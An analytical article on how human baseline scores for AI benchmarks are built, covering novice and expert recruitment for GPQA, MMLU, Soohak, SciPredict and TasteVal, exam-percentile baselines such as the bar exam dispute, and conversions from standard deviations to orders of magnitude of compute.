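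The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab nevertheless puts both sets of Mechanical Turk workers in its "average human" tier, although one group had to pass an exam and the MMLU paper mentions no such requirement for the other. Its "skilled generalist" score of 96.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, also comes from people who had passed a qualification exam, and they had at least a bachelor's degree.

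### Students who know part of the job

Many tasks are impossible for a complete beginner. A person who has never used a mouse would presumably finish almost none of OSWorld's desktop tasks. The computer science students who scored 72.4% were new to the programs but very experienced with computers, so they could guess where a setting was or recognise a familiar menu.

This group is a sensible low end of the scale for some purposes. A company that wants to know whether an AI can replace a capable new employee should compare it with someone who is good with computers but new to the software. But the group's score is too high to be the low end for all adults. Office workers without technical training would probably score lower, and people who rarely use a computer lower still.

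Students also differ from the other groups because the same student can be a novice on one benchmark and close to an expert on another. A computer science student is well on the way to being an in-domain specialist in programming, but would be a novice on a test of laboratory biology. On the MATH benchmark, the 40% that the Lab classifies as "skilled generalist" comes from a single computer science PhD student. Readers therefore learn very little about a baseline from the word "student" unless the researchers also report the subject and year of study.

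### PhDs from other fields on GPQA

For very hard science questions, researchers have used novices with far more education than the average adult. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's questions and tried to make them "Google-proof", so that a web search wouldn't be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the main set as 448 questions with four options each. Specialists who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant science got 65% right. Highly skilled non-experts got 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question.

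These non-experts were out-of-domain PhDs, about as educated as the specialists and as used to difficult exams.

The gap between out-of-domain PhDs and specialists varies by science, which the overall average doesn't show. On the main set, the gap was 24 points in biology (43% versus 67%) and 41 points in chemistry (31% versus 72%). Outsiders may know more biology to begin with, or biology answers may be easier to find online.

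#### How the Diamond questions were chosen

AI developers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the benchmark's creators chose based on human validators' answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, a question qualified if both specialists who tried it were right and most of the non-experts were wrong. The human scores usually reported with the subset come from the same validators.

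| Questions | Out-of-domain PhDs | In-domain specialists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set (448) | 34% | 65% | 31 points |
| Diamond (198) | 22% | 81% | 59 points |

The gap between specialists and outsiders almost doubled, although nobody recruited different people or gave them more time. Part of the increase is real, because some questions separate the two groups better than others. The rest comes from chance results that the selection of questions preserved.

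To see how this works, suppose that three non-experts try each question and that each of them has the same probability p of getting any question right. The selection keeps a question only if at most one of the three is right. Among the questions it keeps, the average share of correct answers is

p / (1 + 2p)

If all three guess, p is 25% and they score 17% on the selected questions. The score is below 25% only because the selection removes many of their lucky guesses. At p = 34%, the non-experts' score on the main set, the formula gives 20%, which is close to the 22% on Diamond. So luck alone could produce a drop as large as the real one, even if the Diamond questions were no harder for outsiders than the rest. The score can't exceed one third for any p, because at most one of the three is right on any selected question.

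This also helps explain how educated people with web access could do worse than chance. Wrong options that look right to an outsider may contribute, since the question writers wanted questions that a superficial search couldn't answer, but scores could fall below chance without them. A new group of out-of-domain PhDs of the same ability would probably score between 22% and 34% on Diamond, depending on how much the questions really differ in difficulty.

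The specialists' score, by contrast, is raised by this selection, because a question is kept when they get it right, even by guessing. If both specialists had to be right on every question, they would have scored 100%. The published score is 81.2%, so the rule had exceptions, possibly for specialists who recognised their own mistake afterwards, but the selection still raises the score.

#### New specialists on the same questions

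OpenAI later provided a partial test of this when it recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for the release of its o1 model (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists their score as 69.7%, 11.5 points lower than the original specialists' 81.2%.

A drop was to be expected, because the original specialists' lucky answers had helped decide which questions stayed in, and the new group had no such advantage. The new group's score is also about five points above the specialists' 65% on the main set, as expected if Diamond's questions are slightly easier for specialists. The selection favoured questions that specialists could answer, so Diamond is hard only for outsiders and for the AI models of the time, despite its reputation as the hardest part of GPQA.

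Selection may not be the only reason. OpenAI describes the participants only as "experts with PhDs" and does not report how many there were, how long they had, or whether chemists answered only chemistry questions. If some of them answered questions outside their own field, they were out-of-domain PhDs on those questions, which would also have lowered their score. The published figures are not detailed enough to separate this effect from that of selection.

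OpenAI announced o1 as the first model to surpass human experts on Diamond, where it scored 77.3% with a single attempt per question. That score beat the experts OpenAI had recruited but was about four points below the original expert baseline of 81.2%. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) still uses the lower figure, listing GPQA's expert baseline as 70%, next to 92% for GPT-5.2.

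Some pages confuse GPQA's main set with Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard on which the best model has 96.3%, describes Diamond as 198 questions on which experts get 65% and non-experts 34%, but those are the scores for the main set. They may happen to be closer than the official Diamond figures to what new people would score on Diamond. They also make the gap between experts and non-experts 31 points instead of 59. At the roughly 12 points per order of magnitude that Denain found, that makes the gap about two and a half orders of magnitude wide instead of about five.

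A novice baseline of 22% is also below chance, so the models' curve never crosses it, though it would at least cross a baseline of 34%.

OpenAI retested only the specialists. Comparing their 69.7% with the novices' original 21.9% gives a gap of 48 points, which is too large because the selection effect still affects the novice score but not the specialist score. Both baselines should come from new participants, tested on the same questions under the same conditions.

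### Novices in a 2026 biology study

More recent novice scores come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which studied how much AI models help people who don't know biology. It compared novices who could use AI with novices who could only use the web. The web-only group's scores can also serve as a human baseline.

The study defines novices as people with "little to no experience conducting complex biological experiments". It relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. Ten people from outside science and engineering answered the multiple-choice and short written questions over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film, communications or psychology. Another 47 people, who had a technical background and could program in Python, worked on the coding tasks, usually one each.

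The study has scores for both novices and experts without AI on four of its benchmarks. The table shows two of them:

| Benchmark | Novices | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 22.2% | 17 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 31.0% | 21 points |

Novices and experts could both search the web, and the novices had more time per question, so haste is unlikely to explain their low scores.

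The percentages are low for everyone because of the format. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if the person selects every correct statement and no wrong ones. Tossing a coin for each statement would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. The novices' 5.1% may include some real knowledge, but it can't be much. Their score also isn't comparable with the 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25%.

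Such strict scoring can make a large difference in knowledge look small in percentage points. On the virology test, the experts were right more than four times as often as the novices, but the gap in percentage points is less than a third of the gap on GPQA Diamond. Whether the width is also small depends on how quickly models gain points on the same format.

Relying on self-reported backgrounds is risky. In one of the post-task notes that the study reproduces, a participant working without AI mentions drawing on "my past wet lab work" (hands-on laboratory work). This person may still fit the description "little to no experience", but in a group of ten, one person with relevant training can raise the average noticeably. A short questionnaire about courses and laboratory work would have shown how far each participant was from being a beginner.

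The coding tasks show how much preparation can change a novice's score. On one long task, participants without AI averaged 58%, slightly more than those with AI. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the published paper containing the key information. People given the right paper are still novices by background, but their scores reflect how well they can read and apply it.

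### Matching the group to the range

Crowdworkers are the natural choice to represent the median adult on tasks that most adults do, such as reading a text or solving a simple puzzle. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them in a few days. They are less useful on specialised tests, because their scores are close to chance and it is hard to tell whether they didn't know the answers or didn't try. People hired through a company, like the Surge AI participants, are more likely to answer attentively, but the company may select people who are more able than the public.

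A proper sample of the population would avoid relying on whoever signs up. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. It requires this education because many real-world abilities depend on schooling. The requirement also excludes the least educated adults, so even this sample would not reach the bottom of the whole population. The main advantage of such a sample is that it would produce a distribution of scores, so an analyst could set the novice line at the median or the tenth percentile and readers could see what difference the choice makes.

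Out-of-domain PhDs are the best choice of novice for measuring the range from untrained to trained. A gap between a physicist and a chemist on chemistry questions mostly reflects training in chemistry, whereas a gap between a crowdworker and a chemist also reflects general education, practice at exams and willingness to think about a question for half an hour. However, the scores of out-of-domain PhDs don't show how ordinary adults would do. This matters less on the hardest multiple-choice tests, such as GPQA, where out-of-domain PhDs are already near chance and crowdworkers could hardly do much worse. The choice between the two groups matters most on tests of medium difficulty like MMLU, where an educated outsider knows many answers that a less educated one doesn't.

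Students are most useful when a task has prerequisites, as on OSWorld, or when the analyst wants to study people at the start of a career. Novices chosen because they lack particular experience, like those in the biology study, suit questions about what people without training could achieve. In both cases, researchers should specify which skill the participants lack, because someone can lack one skill and have most of the others.

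An average working chemist, lawyer or programmer marks the bottom of the range from ordinary to best practitioner. Crowdworkers, students and PhDs from other fields can't mark that level, and researchers who recruit average practitioners usually call them experts.

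## Recruiting experts: credentials, matched specialists and top performers

Researchers usually count someone as an expert if they hold a credential such as a doctorate, specialise in the subject of the questions they answer, or have already done well in competitions, courses or a trial round. Many studies combine these criteria, and some simply ask participants whether they are experts.

A credential shows what someone once studied, which may have little to do with the questions they are asked. Matching people to questions in their own specialism addresses this, but it doesn't show how good they are at that specialism. Past results do, as long as the earlier task resembled the new one.

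### PhDs and Olympiad medallists on the same problems

Doctorates were a poor guide to performance on Soohak, a benchmark of newly written mathematics problems that range from Olympiad to research level. In *SOOHAK*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 79 of the problems to five teams of five people. The teams had about four and a half hours and could use the internet and mathematical software, but not AI. In the table, IMO stands for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

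| Team | Members | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| B | Mathematics undergraduates with contest experience, including one IMO silver medal | 30 (38%) |
| C | Mathematics students with two IMO gold medals and one silver | 25 (32%) |
| A | Computer science students with IMO bronze medals and honourable mentions | Fewer than 25 |
| D | Mathematics students with a background in programming contests | Fewer than 25 |
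| E | PhD holders in mathematics and computer science, most with published research in mathematics | Fewer than 25 |

So the team with the most advanced training scored below two teams of students. If an analyst used Team B's score as the bottom of a skill range and the PhD holders' score as the top, the range would have a negative width.

Son and colleagues attribute the result to a "task-format mismatch" rather than a difference in ability. The time limit favoured people who look for short solutions, as contest training teaches. Five people working for four and a half hours have about 17 minutes of one person's time for each of 79 problems, while mathematicians often needed a day or more to write one problem for the hardest part of the benchmark. The problems also came from many branches of mathematics, so deep knowledge of one branch helped with only a few.

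The content probably favoured the students too. Of the 79 problems, 30 came from the hardest part of the benchmark and 49 were easier. The researchers had an AI model label the whole benchmark by type, and it classed 57% of the easier problems and 23% of the hardest as Olympiad-style. If the same proportions held among the 79, about 35 were the kind of problem that medallists had practised for years.

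There was only one team for each background, so differences in teamwork could also explain part of the gap. Team B divided the work, cross-checked answers and got 79% of the 38 problems it attempted right. Team C worked in parallel, with some internal competition, and got 57% of its 44 attempts right. The researchers also report that conditions varied between sessions and that people seemed more engaged when they shared a room.

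Past performance predicted the results better than a doctorate did, but only roughly. Team C had better medals than Team B but solved five fewer problems, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Contest results seem to identify people who are good at this format, but not to rank them reliably.

### What a broad test does to a specialist

People with a doctorate in the right science can still score low if the questions cover the whole science. WMDP is a set of four-option questions about knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. In the human data behind the September 2026 tier scheme, PhDs in the matching field scored 43% on WMDP's chemistry questions and 61% on its biology questions. If they either knew an answer or guessed at random, the chemists knew about 24% of the answers and the biologists about 47%. The best AI models in the same comparison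 scored 81% on chemistry and 88% on biology.

Breadth is a likely reason. A polymer chemist may not have thought about toxicology since university, and on those questions is closer to an educated outsider than to a specialist. Suppose a test covers n subfields equally, and a specialist gets a share a right in their own subfield and a share b in the others. Their overall score is then

b + (a − b) / n

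With a = 90% and b = 35%, this gives:

| Subfields on the test | Specialist's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 41% |

The specialist is the same person in every row. Denain found that scores on GPQA Diamond rise by 12 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute. At that rate, if the test widened from one subfield to ten, a model would need about four OOMs less compute to match the expert. Under these assumptions, a score of 43% corresponds to a test with about seven subfields. The real chemists' score may have other causes, such as faulty questions or little interest in weapons chemistry.

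A test's breadth lowers AI models' scores much less than a person's, because the models' training text covers every subfield. A broad test therefore favours a model over any one person, even if a specialist in each question's subfield would beat the model on that question.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the expert baseline is for. A laboratory that would otherwise ask one chemist about everything should compare the AI with one chemist on the full test. A company with a large research department should compare it with specialists who each answer questions on their own subject, because that is who the company would ask without AI.

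### People who describe themselves as experts

Asking people about their expertise is easy, and online platforms let researchers filter participants by their answers. A November 2026 experiment shows that such a filter can achieve little. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to classify uses of the word "they" in Reddit comments. The word could refer to several people, to an unspecified person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or to one specific person. Participants read a 250-word explanation and practised on ten examples before classifying 48 comments. Random guessing would be correct about 33% of the time.

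| Group | People | Evidence of expertise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers claiming no expertise | 25 | None | 69.0% |
| Crowdworkers claiming expertise | 41 | Listed skills in "English language" on Prolific | 68.5% |
| Local students | 7 | High performance in linguistics classes | 80.8% |

The crowdworkers who claimed expertise did no better than those who didn't. This is weak evidence against the value of linguistics, because Prolific's category was vague. Hartmann had assumed that "English language" meant linguistics, since the only similar option was "English literature", but native speakers could choose it just because they write well. Some participants had studied linguistics, judging by their comments, and others probably had not.

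The local students scored 12 points higher than the crowdworkers, although English was not their first language. Their lecturers' assessments may be a better filter than a box ticked on a form. But there were only seven students, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of them had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which is unusually close to the subject of the test.

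Hartmann and a colleague with expertise in linguistics classified comments independently, which gives a hint of what a fully trained linguist would score. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 (1 is perfect). With three equally common categories, this means they gave the same answer about 89% of the time. A baseline of 89% would be 20 points above the score of the crowdworkers who called themselves experts.

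#### Selecting people by their scores

Hartmann also tried to improve the expert group after testing. From the 48 people in the two expert groups, Hartmann removed those who scored below chance on comments that required looking up the surrounding discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20 people averaged 78.5%, about eight points more than the original 48.

Part of that gain is luck, because a person who would get 70% in the long run will often score six or seven points higher or lower on 48 questions. Even if all participants had been equally good, keeping the top half would have raised the average by about five points. The participants surely differed in skill, so luck explains less than five points of the gain, but the selected group would probably score lower on a new set of comments.

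The selection also excluded some good people. Only two of the seven local students were among the final 20, although the seven had a higher average than the final 20. The rule about comments with missing context probably removed most of the other five, and each person saw only four such comments.

One of the local students had the highest individual score, 95.7%. The best AI model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, so it would be well above an expert line set at any group's average but slightly below one set at the best person's score. The 27-point gap between the self-described experts and the best student would correspond to more than two orders of magnitude, at 12 points per order of magnitude.

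### Scientists matched to their subfields

In principle, matching people to questions avoids vague labels and doesn't penalise people for a benchmark's breadth. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question describes an experiment, such as a test of three catalysts, and asks what the researchers found. The questions cover 33 subfields, and the organisers assigned scientists to questions in or near their own specialism. About three quarters of these scientists had doctorates, and most of the others had master's degrees.

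The scientists answered each question twice. Before their second attempt they received background knowledge that other experts had compiled, mostly from earlier studies. In whole questions, the published percentages correspond to these results:

| Science | Questions | Right without background | Right with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 102 | 9 (8.8%) | 10 (9.8%) |
| Biology | 203 | 47 (23.2%) | 48 (23.6%) |
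| Physics | 100 | 26 (26.0%) | 27 (27.0%) |
| All | 405 | 82 (20.2%) | 85 (21.0%) |

With the background knowledge, the scientists answered one more question correctly in each science. AI models gained about three percentage points from the same material. The scientists' small gain could mean that they were well matched to the questions, because specialists already know the background to experiments in their own subfield. But it could also mean that they were poorly matched, because a few bullet points wouldn't give a zoologist the expertise of a particle physicist.

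That example is real. The specialisms listed for the people who answered the particle physics questions include zoology, and those for catalysis include digital technologies in education. Someone with an unusual career may be well qualified despite such a label, but the matches were probably not all close. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 39 people, including seven physicists. Seven is too few to have a separate specialist for each of the nine physics subfields.

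Physics had the highest score and also some of the strangest matches, although looser matching should have lowered scores. Comparing the matched scientists with scientists from distant subfields on the same questions would have shown how much the matching affected scores.

The scores are low partly because some results were hard to predict. Each scientist also rated how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. They answered about 5% of questions correctly when they thought prediction was impossible and about 80% when they thought it was very feasible. They could evidently tell which outcomes followed from known principles, and more expertise would not have made the others easy.

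This leaves little room between novices and experts. About 40% of the questions were multiple-choice with three or four options, so guessing on those alone would give an overall score of 10 to 13%. The matched scientists scored less than 11 points above that. A narrow gap on such a benchmark reflects how unpredictable experiments are, and is weak evidence of how much scientists know.

### Paying researchers to prepare and keeping the best attempt

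*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) has the most elaborate expert baseline among these studies. It is meant to compare AI models with strong human researchers at designing AI experiments. Each of its eight tasks sets a goal, such as getting the best results from a fixed training method by selecting better data. The participant describes experiments in words, an AI coding agent carries them out, and the participant decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one chip or 120 hours in total.

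Several of their choices raised the expert baseline. They hired 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, from employers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This excluded both outsiders and AI researchers from unrelated specialisms, so the range of tasks did little to lower the participants' scores.

They then paid each person to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. At that stage, the participants knew only the rough topic. This preparation should help someone whose knowledge is a few years old, but the size of the effect is unknown because every participant prepared. SciPredict's tiny gain is a poor guide to it, because that gain came from reading a list of facts, which is very different from a day or two of study.

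Finally, at least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert line. With 24 people and eight tasks, there were three attempts per task on average. If experts' results follow a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three 0.85. The expert line is then at roughly the 71st percentile of an already selective group for a task with two attempts, and the 80th for a task with three.

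Jaffe and Sherburn compare participants by how much computing their experiments needed to reach the same result, excluding the compute used to train the AI models themselves. On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, and Opus 4.7 was half as efficient as that attempt. If a typical expert needed twice as much computing as the best one, Opus 5.5 would be 4.6 times as efficient as the typical expert, and Opus 4.7 would match the typical expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so in this example models would overtake the typical expert about three months before the best one.

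The comparison also favours the humans, because each model's result is an average over six runs per task, while the humans' result is the best of a few. That is reasonable for testing whether AI has passed strong researchers, but it would be misleading as an estimate of how AI compares with an average researcher.

Even these experts lacked practice in the format. A monitoring program rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten. Rejected experiments used no computing time, so the effect on the results may have been small, but a practice task would have removed most of the doubt. The PhD holders on Soohak similarly knew their subject but were less used to the kind of test.

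### How loosely researchers use the word

A human run on TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, which few research groups can afford. Other groups use the word "expert" for people who are much easier to find. *Neo-Classic* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on classical Chinese poetry, and its "human experts" were poetry enthusiasts from leading universities. The researchers describe them as a "domain-specialist baseline" and report no requirement for a literature degree, qualifying test or published work. They asked participants only whether they already knew the poems.

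The enthusiasts may well be good at it. When asked to put the eight shuffled lines of a poem back in order, they succeeded 48% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about once in 40,000 attempts, and the best AI model reached 36% even with expert guidance in its instructions. Most of the poets whose new work appears in the benchmark were also students and young scholars, so enthusiasts of the same kind are a natural comparison. But a professor who has taught classical verse for thirty years might do much better, which would put 48% closer to the middle of the human range than to its top.

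The university graduates in the study's lower human group took part unpaid, as a game, while the enthusiasts were paid. The two groups therefore differed in motivation as well as in knowledge of poetry.

"Expert" can therefore refer to a student whose hobby is the subject, a crowdworker who ticked a box claiming expertise, a scientist with a doctorate in a neighbouring field, or the best of three professional researchers after days of paid study. An analyst who compares widths across benchmarks using any score labelled "expert" mixes these groups together.

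### Specifying an expert group

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by describing the group before they recruit it. The following procedure uses a hypothetical benchmark of 400 chemistry questions as an example.

1. **Decide which level the line should mark.** To represent ordinary practitioners, recruit chemists who have worked in their subfield within the last three years. To represent the top of the profession, recruit people with exceptional results, and check that those results came from similar work. A medal for fast problem-solving is a poor qualification for a test of laboratory planning.

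2. **Sort the questions by subfield.** If the 400 questions fall into eight subfields of 50, ask chemists who won't take part what background qualifies someone for each subfield. Write down which neighbouring specialisms count, so that nobody has to improvise when a specialist is hard to find. Exclude anyone who wrote or reviewed the questions.

3. **Verify the background.** Look at publications, employment or course results instead of relying on self-description. A short qualifying test can help, but it should use separate questions, with a pass mark fixed in advance. Report how many people failed, because a strict pass mark raises the expert line by itself.

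4. **Give everyone the same preparation.** Two hours of reading and ten practice questions in the final format would be a modest version. If longer preparation is affordable, let a random half of the group do without it, which would show how much it adds.

5. **Include some questions from outside each person's subfield.** Each chemist might answer the 50 questions in their own subfield and 20 from the other seven. The difference between the two scores shows how much the matching matters, and the second score shows how an individual specialist would do on the whole test.

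6. **Choose the statistic before seeing the results.** Use the average or the median for ordinary practitioners, and report the best score separately. If the best people are to mark the line, test them again on new questions, so that a lucky first result doesn't become the standard.

7. **Publish individual scores.** List each person's subfield, years of experience and result without their name. Other analysts can then move the line to a different level or remove a doubtful match.

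With five chemists per subfield, the published expert baseline might be labelled "average of 40 working chemists, each on questions from their own subfield, after two hours of preparation". Readers could use the same data to work out the score of a typical chemist on the whole test, or of the best one in the group.

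## Inferring human scores from exam percentiles

Recruiting 40 working chemists is slow and expensive. If a benchmark is built from real exams, researchers can use exam percentiles instead. They choose a percentile to represent expert performance, such as the 95th, where a candidate scored higher than 95% of the others. They then find the exam score at that percentile and convert it into a share of questions answered correctly.

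### How MMLU got its 89.8%

The best-known baseline inferred from exam percentiles is MMLU's higher human score, an expert score of about 89.8%. MMLU's "Professional Medicine" subject uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, on which a candidate at the 95th percentile gets around 87% right. Hendrycks and colleagues also used the 95th percentile for the other exams behind MMLU, and made "an educated guess" where they had no such figure. They presumably averaged these numbers over the 57 subjects to get the expert score, but they don't describe that step or list which subjects rely on guesses.

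Quite a few MMLU subjects probably have no corresponding exam with published percentiles. Likely examples are "Global Facts", "Moral Scenarios" and "Miscellaneous", which covers pop culture. Some other questions were written for undergraduate courses or for readers of Oxford University Press books.

Even fairly bad guesses would not change the result much. If 30 of the 57 subjects relied on guesses and each guess was six points too high, the average would be about three points too high. Correcting for this would shrink the gap between the 89.8% estimate and the crowdworkers' score from 55 points to 52. The effect would be somewhat larger if the gap were measured in compute, because accuracy rises more slowly near the top of the curve.

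The bigger problem is that no person or group ever scored 89.8% on MMLU. The figure describes an imaginary candidate in the top 5% in medicine, law, accounting, abstract algebra and European history at once. A real doctor in the top 5% on the medical exam would probably do much worse on the law questions. The closest real equivalent would be 57 people who each answered only the questions in their best subject. Some of them would be teenagers, since many of MMLU's subjects are at high-school level.

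A high percentile also doesn't guarantee a high score. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, where it got 49 of the 229 marks on the text-only questions. The researchers scaled this up to 77 out of 360, assuming the questions with images were equally hard, and estimated that GPT-4 was between the 80th and 90th percentiles. A candidate needed only about 97 marks, or 27%, to be in the top tenth. A benchmark made from this exam would therefore have its expert line at 27% if the line were set at the 90th percentile, while the 95th percentile on the American medical exam is at 87%.

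### The bar exam dispute

A percentile is a position within a group, so the percentile for a given score depends on which candidates it is compared with. On the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put these scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the 90th percentile that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 came from. OpenAI cited sources for its other exam percentiles but not for this one, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles for it. The number matches a chart from the February 2019 sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 Illinois candidates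 were repeating the exam. Repeaters also do worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates.

The table shows the percentile of a score of 300 in four groups. Interpolating from Martínez's figures also gives the 95th-percentile score in each group.

| Group | Percentile of a score of 300 | Score at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 313 |
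| July candidates | 70th | 328 |
| First-time candidates | 64th | 347 |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 353 |

GPT-4's actual score was two points lower, which put it at the 68th percentile of July candidates, the 62nd of first-time candidates and the 45th of those who passed. (The paper's abstract gives 48th for the last group, which is the figure for a score of 300.)

The right-hand column matters more for human baselines. An expert threshold set at "the 95th percentile on the bar exam" could mean anything from 313 to 353 points, depending on the group of candidates, a difference of a tenth of the scale. First-time candidates are probably the best group for measuring the range among law graduates, because this group counts people who fail repeatedly only once. Those who passed are closer to practising lawyers, although most have hardly practised yet.

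Two of the rows rely on an assumption. Martínez had no list of first-time candidates' scores, so he assumed that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 287.6. He worked out their standard deviation (SD) from a pass mark and the share of people who failed:

SD = (pass mark − mean) / z

Here z is the number of SDs between the mean and the pass mark. In his results, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. On a bell curve, 270 is then half an SD below the mean, so one SD is about 35 points. Removing the 31% who failed gives the percentile among those who passed. A score of 300 is at the 64th percentile of all first-time candidates, which becomes (64 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 48% among those who passed.

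VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first ran GPT-4 through the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. Both sides agree on the multiple-choice half, where Martínez repeated the test and got almost the same accuracy. He is less sure of the essay results, because the lawyers who graded the essays had neither the official marking guidelines nor a bar examiner's training. Even with their marks, GPT-4 was only at the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates on the essays, compared with the 79th on the multiple-choice questions.

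### From percentiles to standard deviations

Percentiles are awkward for measuring distance. Most candidates are bunched in the middle, so going from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes only a few extra points, while going from the 89th to the 99th takes many. Analysts therefore often convert percentiles into SDs above or below the mean, again assuming a bell curve:

z = Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the percentile written as a fraction, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The 50th percentile is at the mean, the 84th is 1 SD above it, the 95th is 1.64 SDs above, and the 99.9th is 3.1 SDs above.

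Ryan Greenblatt used this conversion in the Redwood Research essay where he equates a tenfold increase in effective compute with slightly more than one SD. He started from OpenAI's exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because GPT-3.5 couldn't read images, he used the results for a version of GPT-4 that couldn't either.

| Exam | GPT-3.5's percentile | GPT-4's percentile | Gap in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
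| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 |
| SAT (college admission), reading and maths | 87th and 70th | 93rd and 89th | 0.5 |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate school admission) | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 |
| GRE Verbal | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced high-school maths) | 0th to 7th | 43rd to 59th | 1.9 |

On the LSAT, for example, the 40th percentile is 0.25 SDs below the mean and the 83rd is 0.95 above it, a gap of 1.2 SDs. The five gaps also average 1.2.

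Greenblatt next estimated how much more effective compute GPT-4 had than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was trained with an estimated tenth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI charged about a twentieth as much per token for it, so it was probably a smaller model trained for about as long. He concluded that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs more. Dividing 1.2 SDs by that gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, which he rounded to about one.

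The 95th percentile is 1.64 SDs above the median, so a model would need about 44 times as much effective compute (about 1.6 OOMs more) to go from the median to the 95th percentile. Going from the 5th percentile to the 95th would take 3.3 OOMs.

### How far to trust one SD per OOM

The estimate depends heavily on which exams are included. Combining the smallest gap (the SAT) with the largest compute difference gives a third of a standard deviation per order of magnitude of compute, which puts the 95th percentile 4.9 orders of magnitude above the median. Combining the largest gap (AP Calculus) with the smallest compute difference reduces that distance to 0.9 orders of magnitude.

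OpenAI's table includes exams that would widen this range. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 got the same marks on GRE Writing and on both AP English exams, so the extra compute produced no gain on those. On the bar exam, which Greenblatt also left out, the 85-point gap between the two models is about 2.4 SDs among first-time candidates. The five exams he used fall between these extremes, but a different five could easily have given 0.5 or 2 SDs.

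The models' scores also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Martínez tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam with a bare instruction, and again with detailed instructions and worked examples. Its score rose from about the 64th percentile of first-time candidates to the 87th. This gain of nearly 0.8 SDs, with no change to the model, is most of what Greenblatt attributes to a tenfold increase in compute.

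#### Other models

One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rate, so Greenblatt looked for others. OpenAI's reasoning models improved by about one SD from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, on both programming contests and AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large. These gains match his estimate well, though the models were trained heavily on mathematics and programming problems.

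His other two comparisons give much higher rates. Between hours 15 and 40 of its training, a version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to better than the best. That is a gain of perhaps 1.9 SDs for slightly less than three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt distrusts this figure because progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast and other evidence from Go suggests slower progress. The relation between brain size and IQ gives 2 to 6 SDs per OOM, but using it requires treating a larger brain like a larger training run. At 4 SDs per OOM, the median would be only 0.4 OOMs from the 95th percentile.

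Meta's Llama 3 models would be a natural second test, because Meta ran them on many of the same exams. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the share of questions answered correctly, or a scaled score for the GRE, so anyone repeating Greenblatt's calculation would first have to convert every result to a percentile with the exam boards' tables. The results are also noisy, with margins of error reaching about 16 percentage points in either direction on AP Calculus, for which Meta used a single practice exam.

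#### Ceilings and wide grades

AP exams have only five grades, so each grade corresponds to a range of percentiles. On AP Calculus BC, a 4 covers the 43rd to the 59th percentile, so about 41% of candidates got the top grade, a 5. A model with a 5 could rank anywhere from slightly above average to the top. The gap between GPT-4's 4 and GPT-3.5's 1 is at least 1.3 SDs and has no upper limit, because the lowest grade extends down to the weakest candidate. Greenblatt's figure of 1.9 SDs is close to the gap between the midpoints of the two ranges.

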